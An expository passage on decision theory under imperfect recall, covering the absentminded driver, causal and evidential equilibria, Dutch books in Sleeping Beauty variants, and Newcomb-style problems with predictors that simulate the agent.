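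So the causal view seems to fit the driver as described better than a review in which he can revise his future actions but not his past ones. The objection still has some force, because the driver is supposed to imagine his reasoning coming out differently here but the same at the other intersection, even though he knows the two pieces of reasoning are identical. If he takes that correlation into account, it should apply to his past choices as much as to his future ones. This leads to the evidential approach, where he evaluates a change as though he made it at every visit.

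Aumann and colleagues also challenge Piccione and Rubinstein to produce an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. The two reply that it would be just as hard to produce an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves. If the driver's reasoning has to follow from consistent assumptions, the scenario can't contain a paradox, whatever the assumptions are. Piccione and Rubinstein think it is plausible to assume either that the driver controls only the present visit or that the driver also controls later visits, and that neither assumption is right in every case.

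Piccione and Rubinstein describe an intermediate proposal, due to Battigalli, in which the agent controls its present action and also its actions at information sets that its original plan would never reach. Suppose an agent can stop and get 1, or go on and then choose between 0 and 2. It plans to stop, and to choose 0 if it ever goes on. If it can change only the first action, going on looks worse than stopping, so it keeps the plan. Under Battigalli's rule it can change both actions, so it rejects the plan in favor of going on and choosing 2. Every optimal plan passes Battigalli's stricter test, and every plan that passes is a CDT equilibrium. For the driver the two tests are the same, because he has only one information set.

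### Later assessments by philosophers

In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz argues that there is no real inconsistency, and he bases this on what carrying out a strategy requires. As Milano and Perea explain the argument, a strategy specifies what the driver does each time he sees an exit. He can carry out a whole strategy from the bar, but at an intersection he may already have passed the first exit, and then it is too late to carry out all of it.

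This helps explain how the driver's evaluation of strategies can change without giving him a reason to abandon his plan. If he can choose only his present action, he is choosing among actions rather than strategies, and the available actions are equally good.

Schwarz's *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015) raises doubts about how general the causal solution is. With a biased coin, causal decision theory leads to the familiar 2/3. Without one, according to Milano and Perea, Schwarz divides the driver's uncertainty into three possibilities: he is at the first intersection and would continue at the second, he is at the first and would exit at the second, or he is at the second. The driver holds the probabilities of these possibilities fixed when he compares his options. The more confident he is that he will continue, the better exiting looks, and he can get stuck at a level of confidence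 where the options are tied.

Schwarz finds that this level is either 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether a uniformity condition holds. The first figure comes from the same calculation as before, with the driver's uncertainty about what he will do taking the place of the coin. The second follows if he is certain that he does the same thing at both intersections. Let k be his confidence that he is about to continue. If he is, he continues at both intersections and could equally well be at either. If he is about to exit, he must be at the first. Exiting is then worth 4 × k/2 = 2k. Continuing is worth 1 if he is the kind of driver who continues, and 4 if he is the kind who exits, since he would go on to the second intersection and exit there. That makes

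4(1 − k) + k = 4 − 3k,

which equals 2k when k = 4/5.

The 4 in this sum is the payoff for continuing here and exiting at the next intersection. The driver is certain he won't do this, because he is certain he acts the same way at both intersections. Under causal decision theory he counts it anyway, since continuing here wouldn't cause him to continue there.

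## Choosing for every visit at once

An evidential decision theorist treats his present choice as a choice for every visit, including any he has already made. Without a random device, he would therefore not count the payoff for continuing here and exiting at the next intersection.

The driver doesn't have to believe he can change the past, since exiting now would only be evidence about what he did earlier. If he has a random device, he uses the same probability at each visit but draws separately, so he can still continue at one intersection and exit at the other.

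Choosing for every visit at once removes the paradox for a driver without a random device, which the causal view could not do. If he exits at every visit, he must be at the first intersection, where exiting gets him 0. Continuing at every visit gets him 1, so he keeps the plan he made at the bar.

### EDT equilibrium

Take a plan b and an information set X that the agent reaches with probability R, where R is positive. Let b′ be a plan that differs from b only in its probabilities at X, and suppose the agent would use those probabilities at every visit to X. A double halver values b′ at

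the sum over terminal histories z that pass through X of (P(z | b′) ÷ R) × u(z).

The plan b is an EDT equilibrium if, at every such X, no b′ has a higher value than b.

The probabilities in this formula come from b′, the plan under consideration. The test for time consistency uses the beliefs that went with the original plan, but an evidential agent can't keep those beliefs, because if it uses b′ now, it presumably used b′ on the way here too.

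Tewolde and colleagues point out that checking only pure actions is enough for a CDT equilibrium, but not for this condition. For example, if the driver plans to always continue, the only other pure action is to exit, which is worse. But continuing with probability 2/3 at every visit is better than either.

### Why the number of visits cancels out

Double halving divides a history's probability among its visits, and an evidential agent adds the shares together again. The steps are as follows.

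1. Let K(z) be the number of times history z passes through X. If the agent considers b′, its probability of being at a particular visit on z is P(z | b′) ÷ (K(z) × R).
2. Wherever it is on z, it will receive u(z) at the end. Each visit therefore contributes P(z | b′) × u(z) ÷ (K(z) × R) to the value of b′.
3. There are K(z) such visits. Adding up their contributions cancels K(z) and leaves P(z | b′) × u(z) ÷ R.
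4. Adding up over histories gives the part of the ex ante payoff that comes from histories through X, divided by R.
5. What the agent does at X can't affect whether it gets there the first time, so R is the same for every b′. The payoff from histories that miss X is also the same. The b′ with the highest value at X is therefore the one with the highest ex ante payoff, among plans that differ from b only at X.

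A trip that takes the driver home has probability p(1 − p) and passes two intersections. He gives each of them p(1 − p)/2, and each is worth 4, so they contribute 4p(1 − p). Trips that end at the motel contribute p² in the same way. Every trip reaches an intersection, so R is 1, and the total is 4p − 3p², the same as he calculated at the bar. He therefore chooses p = 2/3 again.

Tewolde and colleagues report that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in the 2022 working paper *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, show that every ex ante optimal plan is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first claim follows from step 5, since a plan that is best overall is also best among plans that differ from it at one information set. The second follows from the earlier slope argument. If a thirder would gain by acting differently on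 a single visit, a small change at every visit would improve the plan, so the plan isn't an EDT equilibrium.

Without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. If the problem has only one information set, as the driver's does, an EDT equilibrium is always ex ante optimal. With several information sets it may not be, because the agent changes its plan at only one of them at a time. In the match nature game, for example, continuing after left, stopping after right and ending with L is an EDT equilibrium worth 2.5, while the optimal plan is worth 3.

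Unlike the causal version, the theorem that optimal plans are EDT equilibria applies even if the agent can't randomize. The cancellation holds for changes of any size, so an agent limited to pure plans will still keep the best one.

### The four pairings on the driver

One can combine each belief rule with each view about what the driver's choice covers. The figures below come from applying the formulas to his payoffs, not from a published table. In the evidential rows, his beliefs change with the plan he is considering.

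| What he chooses | Beliefs | Self-ratifying p | Value at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present action only (CDT) | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Present action only (CDT) | Double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Every visit (EDT) | Double halving | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Every visit (EDT) | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The causal double halver continues too often because he assigns a lower probability than a thirder does to being at the second intersection, where continuing is a mistake.

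The evidential thirder exits too often. He gives each trip a weight proportional to the number of intersections on it, so the trips home get 2p(1 − p) and the trips to the motel get 2p², out of 1 + p visits in total. The value he assigns to p is therefore

(4 × 2p(1 − p) + 1 × 2p²) ÷ (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

The slope is zero when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, which gives p = √21/3 − 1, or about 0.528. This plan looks worth about 1.67 to him, while the optimal plan looks worth 1.6. He is maximizing his average payoff per visit, which he can raise by making fewer visits. Near p = 2/3, a slightly lower p barely changes the total payoff over many trips, but it reduces the number of visits.

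If he instead holds his beliefs about his position fixed while he considers a new plan, he repeats the review for time consistency, which gives 4/9 for a thirder and 1/2 for a double halver. Holding them fixed seems hard to justify for an evidential driver, because it treats his choice as evidence about what he will do at the next intersection but not about what he did at the previous one.

### Betting when every waking looks the same

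Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, finds the same two successful pairings in Sleeping Beauty, and argues that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists halfing. In the same chapter, published separately in 2010 as *Putting a Value on Beauty*, Briggs proves that both pairings are immune to Dutch books in the original problem and in variants of it, as Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

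The core of the proof is a comparison of two sums. Suppose a possible world W has probability P(W) before the experiment and contains N(W) wakings, at each of which Beauty can take a bet with net winnings of X(W). An evidential halfer thinks that if she accepts now, she accepts every time, so she wins N(W) × X(W) in that world. She accepts if

the sum over worlds of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) is positive.

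A causal thirder counts only the present bet, so she uses X(W). But her belief in W is proportional to P(W) × N(W), so she accepts under the same condition. The sum also equals the value, in advance, of the policy of accepting.

The other two pairings miscount the wakings. A causal halfer leaves out N(W), while an evidential thirder includes it twice, once in her belief and once in her winnings. Suppose the bet at each waking loses $1 on tails. In advance, the policy of accepting breaks even when the bet wins $2 on heads. A causal halfer will accept if the bet wins more than $1 on heads, while an evidential thirder will accept only if it wins more than $4.

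Briggs gives a Dutch book against evidential thirders, and it is easy to construct one. Before the experiment, offer Beauty a bet that wins $25 on heads and loses $24 on tails. At each waking, offer her one that wins $10 on tails and loses $30 on heads. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at

(2/3) × $20 − (1/3) × $30 = +$3.33,

so she takes both. After heads she wins $25 and loses $30, and after tails she loses $24 and wins $10 twice. She is down $5 or $4 whatever happens.

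The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information and gets the same offer at every waking. It also assumes that her total winnings are the sum of what she wins at each waking. Conitzer calls games of this kind additive in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, and shows that a causal thirder always maximizes her expected winnings in them, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The driver's problem isn't additive, since he gets 4 for exiting at the second intersection only if he continued at the first.

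### Conitzer's Dutch book

In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", Beauty sees a red piece of paper on one day and a blue one on the other if she wakes on both. A separate coin toss decides the order. If she sees red, she can rule out only the world where the original coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. The three remaining worlds each contain one waking with red paper, so both double halvers and thirders now give heads a probability of 1/3. Briggs considers it a mark against halfing that a colour unrelated to the original coin can change the halfer's belief about it.

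An evidential halfer's bets need not change. If she thinks her choice on seeing red tells her nothing about what she does on seeing blue, she counts one bet in each world and, as before, accepts if heads pays more than $2 for each dollar lost on tails. But if she thinks she would do the same on seeing blue, she counts two losses after tails while also giving tails a probability of 2/3, and she makes the evidential thirder's mistake.

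Conitzer uses this weakness to build a Dutch book. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and a fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can buy a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not in a grey one, she can buy another bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

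| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total if she accepts everything | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The bet before the experiment has an expected gain of 1, so both causal and evidential decision theorists accept it. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three sequences remain possible, and each contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. The probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2 and declines.

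An evidential decision theorist notices that white and black play symmetrical roles. If she accepts in a white room, she has strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. If the coin landed "opposite", she therefore expects to win 9 twice, and she values accepting at

(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4.

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2 overall.

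In advance, always accepting the waking bet is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. It looks better in the white room because she has ruled out "black, then grey", the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money, but still counts what she would win in black rooms.

According to Conitzer, a causal thirder would accuse the evidential halfer of two mistakes that usually cancel. The halfer counts the effect of her action at every similar waking, and she fails to give more probability to worlds with more wakings like this one. The mistakes offset each other exactly if the only similar wakings are the ones she can't tell apart. White and black wakings are similar but distinguishable, so she makes only the first mistake.

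The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that accepting in the white room, instead of declining, raises her probability of accepting in the black room by d. Accepting then looks better than declining by

(2/3) × (9 + 9d) − (1/3) × 24 = 6d − 2,

which is positive whenever d is above 1/3. If d is 0, this is the causal decision theorist's −2. An evidential decision theorist could avoid the Dutch book by insisting that a choice is evidence only about wakings with exactly the same information. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we have some reason to think that the side matters.

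The theorem about EDT equilibrium still holds because the definition of that equilibrium includes this restriction. White and black rooms are separate information sets, and an agent considering a change at one holds its plan at the other fixed, so the optimal plan of declining in both is an EDT equilibrium. Conitzer's argument instead challenges the reason for using the definition. If an agent should treat its choice as evidence about other visits because it reasons the same way there, it seems arbitrary to consider only visits in the same information set.

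Oesterheld proposes an answer, which he developed for other reasons, in a blog post that Treutlein (2017) shared as *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. Roughly, an agent should identify with everything in the world whose behaviour is perfectly correlated with its own. Applied to the coloured rooms, this seems to mean that when Beauty wakes in a white room, she should consider that she might also be in a black one. She then can't exclude "black, then grey", so all four sequences stay equally likely. She values accepting at −3 and declines.

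The drawback is that she has to believe the second coin is equally likely to have landed either way, even though she can see that the room is white. Conitzer considers a similar proposal, which would group white and black wakings together and leave out grey ones. He objects that the grouping is hard to justify without mentioning which bets are on offer, and that beliefs about a coin shouldn't depend on the bets. This objection seems strong if the beliefs are supposed to describe where she is, but weaker if they are only a device for making good choices.

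Conitzer's Dutch book also works with a bookie who knows no more than Beauty does. The bookie could sleep through the experiment alongside her, with the same memory loss, and still make all the right offers. Hitchcock describes a set of bets against thirders that requires a better-informed bookie. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on tails, so she loses 5 either way. But this works only if nobody offers her the second bet again on Tuesday, and if she knew that, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday.

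This result doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account, one waking in the white room and the other in the black. Each assumes that the other would choose as she does, so they accept the same bets and lose. He is more cautious about whether this makes them irrational, since rational people can do badly as a group. But the usual examples of that, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, involve people who want different things, whereas these two want the same thing.

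### What good bets reveal about beliefs

Suppose Beauty bets on heads only when it pays more than $2 for each dollar she would lose on tails. She could be a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, and bets of this kind can't distinguish the two, because her choices depend on her belief multiplied by the number of bets she thinks she is deciding. Betting well is therefore not enough to show that 1/3 or 1/2 is the right probability for heads.

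*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 by trying to settle the decision theory first. It argues that causal decision theory doesn't suit Beauty's problem, so Hitchcock's Dutch book doesn't count against halfers. But if Conitzer's coloured rooms example is a good reason to reject evidential decision theory, the halfer loses this defence against Hitchcock.

A causal halfer might also deny that losing money shows she is irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a game in which causal decision theorists lose $5 and evidential decision theorists gain $5 on average. The post replies that each causal player is paired with another causal player. Given her partner's choice, declining would leave her with an expected loss of $15, so she couldn't do better than losing $5. This reply seems weaker for Beauty, because her partner is herself on another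 day, and before going to sleep she would want to decline on both days.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) shows that even the causal thirder can face a sure loss in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. The paper combines this result with Briggs's bets against evidential thirders to argue for halfing, and with Hitchcock's bets against causal halfers to argue against causal decision theory. It attributes the problem to causal decision theory, which lets outcomes the agent knows are impossible affect her choice. For the same reason, the causal driver without a random device counted a payoff he was certain not to get.

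So each of the four pairings is open to a Dutch book in some version of the problem. The two successful pairings are safe only under conditions like those in Briggs's proof, so we can't identify the right belief rule from immunity to Dutch books alone. Conitzer likewise concludes that the success of causal thirders in additive games doesn't necessarily settle the dispute.

An agent could also review its plan without any beliefs about its position. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends this for AI systems and for teams. The agent can still change only its present action, or its actions at one information set, but it judges the change by its effect on the ex ante payoff. A change at an information set that the plan never reaches has no effect on that payoff, so the agent doesn't need to work out what it would believe there.

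## Predictors that run copies of the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a closed box may contain $1,000,000 and another box certainly contains $1,000. The problem becomes one of imperfect recall if the predictor works by running an exact simulation of the agent and watching what it does. The agent then chooses twice, first in the simulation and later for real, and can't tell either time which choice it is making. Both decision points therefore belong to one information set, like the driver's two intersections, and the choice at the first determines what is in the closed box at the second.

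In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) makes the basic argument that an accurate predictor would need to simulate the person making the choice. If the simulation is conscious, she can't know that she isn't the simulation. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, Treutlein (2017) says that this kind of uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent reasons before it knows where in the problem it is.

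### Newcomb's problem

Let q be the probability that the agent takes one box, drawn afresh each time. It gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box in the simulation and an extra $1,000 if it takes both in reality, so its plan is worth

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

in advance. This is highest at q = 1.

Every history passes through the information set exactly twice, so thirders and double halvers agree that the agent is in the simulation with probability 1/2. Now let it consider changing only its present action, as a causal decision theorist would. In the simulation, taking one box instead of two causes the predictor to fill the closed box, which gains $1,000,000. In reality it only gives up $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

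½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500,

as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The gain is the same for every q, so always taking one box is the only CDT equilibrium. With these payoffs, the agent doesn't even need to think a simulation likely. Any probability above 1/1,001 is enough.

Cooper and colleagues also model a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. After tails he simulates the agent and fills the box accordingly, and after heads he decides at random whether to fill it. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, since the agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder thinks it is in the simulation with probability 1/3, and a halfer with probability 1/4. At the usual payoffs both take one box, but a causal halfer can go wrong at others. If the second box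 held $400,000, taking one box would be worth $750,000 in advance and taking both would be worth $650,000. The thirder values taking one box instead of two at

⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 400,000 ≈ +$66,667,

while the halfer values it at ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 400,000 = −$50,000 and takes both.

### Two transparent boxes

In another version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Neal reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that evidential and causal decision theorists widely agree on taking both boxes here, because the agent can see what it would be leaving behind. Treating the prediction as a simulation changes the answer to taking only one box.

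Let the large box hold $1,000 and the small one $100. The predictor first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If it takes only the large box in the simulation, the real agent faces two full boxes as well. Otherwise the real agent finds the large box empty and takes the $100. (It then knows that it is real, because the predictor never simulates an empty box.)

The agent always sees two full boxes in the simulation, but it sees them again in reality only if it took one box the first time. With probability 1 − q it takes both in the simulation and ends up with $100. With probability q² it takes one box on both occasions and gets $1,000, and with probability q(1 − q) it takes one in the simulation and both in reality, for $1,100. Its plan is worth

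100(1 − q) + 1,000q² + 1,100q(1 − q) = 100 + 1,000q − 100q².

This is the driver's problem with new payoffs. Taking one box corresponds to continuing. The first exit pays 100, home pays 1,100 and the motel pays 1,000. If q is the probability of taking one box, the slope of the expected payoff is 1,000 − 200q. This is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the best plan is to take one box for certain.

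To check which plans are stable, suppose the agent is a thirder who changes only its present action. It is in the simulation with probability 1/(1 + q). There, taking one box leads to two full boxes in reality, worth 1,100 − 100q under its plan, instead of $100. In reality, taking one box costs $100. The expected gain is

(1,000 − 100q)/(1 + q) − 100q/(1 + q) = (1,000 − 200q)/(1 + q).

| Planned q | Probability of being in the simulation | Gain from taking one box now | Value of the plan in advance |
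|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $600 | $575 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $400 | $1,000 |

The gain is always positive, so only q = 1 is stable. In the top row, an agent that plans to take both boxes and sees them full should be certain that it is in the simulation, because the predictor would never offer it two full boxes in reality. It then has good reason to take only one. The other three pairings of a belief rule with a decision theory also lead to q = 1.

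### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Once the agent hears that the coin landed tails, it seems to have nothing to gain by paying. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950.

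Suppose that after heads, the predictor simulates the agent being told that the coin landed tails and asked for the money, to find out whether it would pay. The agent then hears this request exactly once on each branch, in the simulation after heads and in reality after tails. Its information set contains two points on different histories, each with probability 1/2, so Bayes' rule applies without any special principle. Paying in the simulation earns the real agent $10,000, and paying in reality costs it $100. The expected gain is again $4,950.

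No history visits the information set twice, so absentmindedness can't be the reason for paying. On this model the problem has perfect recall by the test in the opening section, like the problem of the coin under the cup. The answer changes because the agent would hear "tails" however the coin landed, so hearing it is no longer evidence that the coin landed tails and gives the agent no reason to revise its plan.

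If the predictor ran the simulation before tossing the coin, the agent would hear the request once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. A thirder would then give probability 1/3 to each of the three decision points. Paying gains $10,000 at one of them, costs $100 at another and makes no difference at the third, so its expected value is $3,300 per visit. The agent makes 1.5 visits on average, so the expected total is the same $4,950.

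### What the argument assumes about the copy

These results require the predictor to run something that the agent could be. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that any reliable predictor must do this. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. Predicting her is therefore "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor must have a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of her.

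Neal agrees that near-perfect prediction would need a simulation, but he thinks a predictor could do fairly well with statistics alone. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps also in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to church lists or library records might be right about 80% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%, so it still conflicts with causal decision theory. But this predictor doesn't simulate anyone, so a resident of the town can't be in a simulation. Neal argues that she should take both boxes because her choice doesn't cause the prediction, even if background factors connect the two.

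Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine what a causal decision theorist should do, since a predictor who is right 75% of the time could be using either method. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody literally simulates it, on the grounds that anything that acts exactly as the agent does should count as a copy. This seems implausible for the predictor in the town, because he would make the same prediction however carefully the resident reasoned, and his records don't reproduce any of her reasoning.

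Taylor's theorem covers Newcomb's problem (with closed or transparent boxes) and counterfactual mugging, as long as the predictor simulates the agent and one can treat the simulation as a separate copy in the environment. Taylor cautions that it isn't clear how to extend the analysis to an agent that simulates its predictor. Such an agent could try to work out the prediction before choosing, but the prediction depends on what the agent would choose after working it out. It's hard to see how a tree with a fixed list of decision points could represent this circular dependence.

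The copy must also be unable to tell that it is a copy. If it could tell, the agent would have two information sets, and its best plan would be to take one box in the simulation and both in reality, for $1,001,000. Treutlein points out that the simulation would then no longer serve its purpose. The predictor therefore has good reason to hide the difference, but he may not be able to. According to Neal, the predictor would have to reproduce the person's surroundings as well as her brain, and quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy. Neal expects that some people would sometimes choose differently from their simulated counterparts. With a program on a digital computer, it is easy to make an exact duplicate in identical artificial surroundings. Tewolde and colleagues cite AI agents that others simulate, or that people deploy many times, as a practical case of imperfect recall.

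Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that a detailed enough simulation of a person's thoughts is conscious. Someone who rejects this might reason that she is conscious, that the simulation isn't, and that she must therefore be real. Neal thinks she should then treat the simulation like any other statistical method and take both boxes. But an accurate simulation would go through the same steps and also take both boxes, so the predictor would leave her closed box empty. A causal decision theorist can accept this and say that it was already too late for her to change what was in the box.

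*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that the simulated agent has to care about its real counterpart's payoff, which may be another weak point. If the simulated agent wants the simulated money instead, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in the simulation too, and the argument for taking one box fails. The decision tree makes this assumption easy to miss because it gives each history a single payoff. The assumption seems reasonable for software built to achieve a goal in the real world, but it is much less obvious for a person who wants the money for herself and would cease to exist when the simulation ended.

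An agent would also seem to need to know how many copies there are. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* puts the probability of being in a simulation at 2/3 if the predictor runs two. But the number can matter less to the choice than to the belief. Suppose the predictor in the original problem runs n simulations and acts on one of them, picked at random. The agent is in a simulation with probability n/(n + 1), but its choice there counts only with probability 1/n. Taking one box is better by

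n/(n + 1) × 1,000,000/n − 1/(n + 1) × 1,000 = 999,000/(n + 1),

which is positive for any n.

How the predictor uses the simulations matters more. If he runs three and follows the majority, the value of the plan in advance is

1,000,000(3q² − 2q³) + 1,000(1 − q).

If the agent always takes one box, the choice in any single simulation makes no difference, because the other two form a majority. A small chance of taking both boxes then has almost no effect on the prediction and sometimes gains $1,000 in reality. The best plan is to take both about once in 6,000 times. Neal likewise finds that randomizing can be best when the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

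### Can beliefs always justify the best plan?

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They consider any problem in which another system, such as a predictor or a twin, depends on the agent's plan. A dependence function gives the probability of each of that system's actions under each plan. They try to find simulations that would produce the same function, give the agent a thirder's beliefs about which simulation it might be in, and check whether a causal decision theorist would keep the ex ante optimal plan.

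In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are prisoners who can each cooperate or defect. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that stops her remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability c, she thinks that Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

1/6 + 2c² − (4/3)c³.

Dorothea can explain this function by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she thinks she is in a simulation with probability 6/7. If she cooperates with probability c, her expected payoff in advance is 2(1 − c) plus 3 times the probability that Theodora cooperates twice. This is highest when c is about 0.88, and Dorothea keeps that plan when she reviews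 it. She would also keep a plan of always defecting, or of cooperating with probability 0.36, even though cooperating with probability 0.36 gives the lowest expected payoff in advance of any plan.

Some dependence functions cannot be produced by any finite number of simulations. Suppose a predictor acts with probability 4c(1 − c), where c is the probability that the agent cooperates. He always acts if the agent mixes evenly and never acts if it is sure to cooperate or sure to defect. But an agent that mixes evenly will sometimes choose the same action in every simulation. The predictor then sees what he would see with an agent that never mixes, so he cannot always act in the first case and never in the second. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can reproduce a function exactly when it can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions with no negative coefficients.

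For such functions, a plan passes the causal review if and only if the ex ante payoff does not slope upward in any direction from that plan. All ex ante optimal plans therefore pass, whichever set of simulations the agent imagines. For functions that are only continuous, one can use increasingly close approximations, whose optimal plans approach those of the original problem. If the function is differentiable, the simulations only need to reproduce its behaviour near the plan the agent is following, and the optimal plans again pass.

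The paper's last method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", uses no simulations. The agent weights each decision point by the expected number of visits, as a thirder does, and also by a number related to how strongly behaviour there responds to the agent's plan. In a version where a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, her own decision has a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two decisions has a weight of 2. Dorothea then thinks she is herself with probability 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. Infinitely many other weightings are allowed, and all lead to the same set of stable plans.

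This freedom makes it hard to see the weights as describing where Dorothea is. But the weights don't depend on the payoffs, so they avoid Conitzer's complaint about beliefs that change with the bets on offer. A bigger worry is that the method assumes an evidential view of which plan is best in advance. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor had read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist making plans at any later date would still choose both boxes. Their theorems show that someone who already thinks one-boxing is the best plan can often find beliefs that support it, but they give a committed two-boxer little reason to adopt those beliefs.

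The approach fails when the dependence function jumps. In one example, a demon gives the agent a bottle of wine, which he poisoned the day before if he predicted that the agent would drink with any positive probability. Clean wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0 and poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best plan is never to drink. But an agent following this plan knows that the wine is clean. If the agent is real, drinking would gain 1. If the agent is in the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So it wants to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no rule for beliefs can prevent this if it gives the agent some chance of being real and excludes situations that can't arise under the agent's plan.

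The theorems also need each copy to randomize independently. Suppose an agent can buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulated agent doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. If the copies randomize independently, the agent does best by buying a box at random, which earns it 50 cents on average. But a copy of a computer program might also use the same random numbers. Any box the agent bought would then be empty, so its best plan is to buy neither. Under that plan the $3 is in a random box, so the real agent could pay $1 for a box worth $1.50 on average. In the simulation its choice makes no difference, since the real agent buys nothing. So if the agent thinks there is any chance that it is real, it wants to buy a box.

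## When several plans ratify themselves

For an agent that can randomize, the ex ante optimal plan is always a CDT equilibrium, but worse plans can be equilibria too. Wei Dai gives an example that changes only the driver's payoffs, to 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second, and 2 for driving past both. The driver should never exit, since driving past both guarantees him the highest payoff.

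### A driver who should never exit

If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff at the bar is

1·(1 − p) + 0·p(1 − p) + 2·p² = 1 − p + 2p².

This is 2 when p = 1 and 1 when p = 0. It is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 7/8.

Suppose the driver is a thirder who changes only his present action, and he continues with probability q at the other intersection. Exiting pays 1 if he is at the first intersection and 0 if he is at the second, so it is worth 1/(1 + q). If he continues at the first, he gets 2 with probability q and otherwise exits at the second for 0. If he continues at the second, he gets 2. Continuing is therefore worth (2q + 2q)/(1 + q), and it is better than exiting by

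(4q − 1)/(1 + q).

| Planned p | Exit now | Continue now | What he prefers | Value at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Exit | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | Continue | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Continue | 2 |

So p = 0, p = 1/4 and p = 1 are all CDT equilibria. Dai thinks the reasoning that supports p = 0 is obviously crazy. A driver who always exits knows he is at the first intersection. He also expects to exit at the second, so continuing now would get him 0, while exiting gets him 1. He therefore exits on every trip and gets half of what he could have had.

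The equilibrium at p = 1/4 is the worst plan available to the driver. It passes the causal review because the review depends on the slope of the ex ante payoff, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. But this equilibrium is fragile. If the driver thinks his probability of continuing, q, is slightly above 1/4, he prefers to continue for certain, and if he thinks it is slightly below, he prefers to exit. Always exiting isn't fragile in this way, because it remains his best response to any q below 1/4.

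Suppose the causal driver always exits, and then starts continuing with probability ε at each intersection. His expected payoff, calculated at the bar, changes by −ε + 2ε². He loses when he continues once and then exits at the second intersection, and gains only when he continues twice. He comes out ahead if ε is above 1/2, but he never finds this out by considering one visit at a time.

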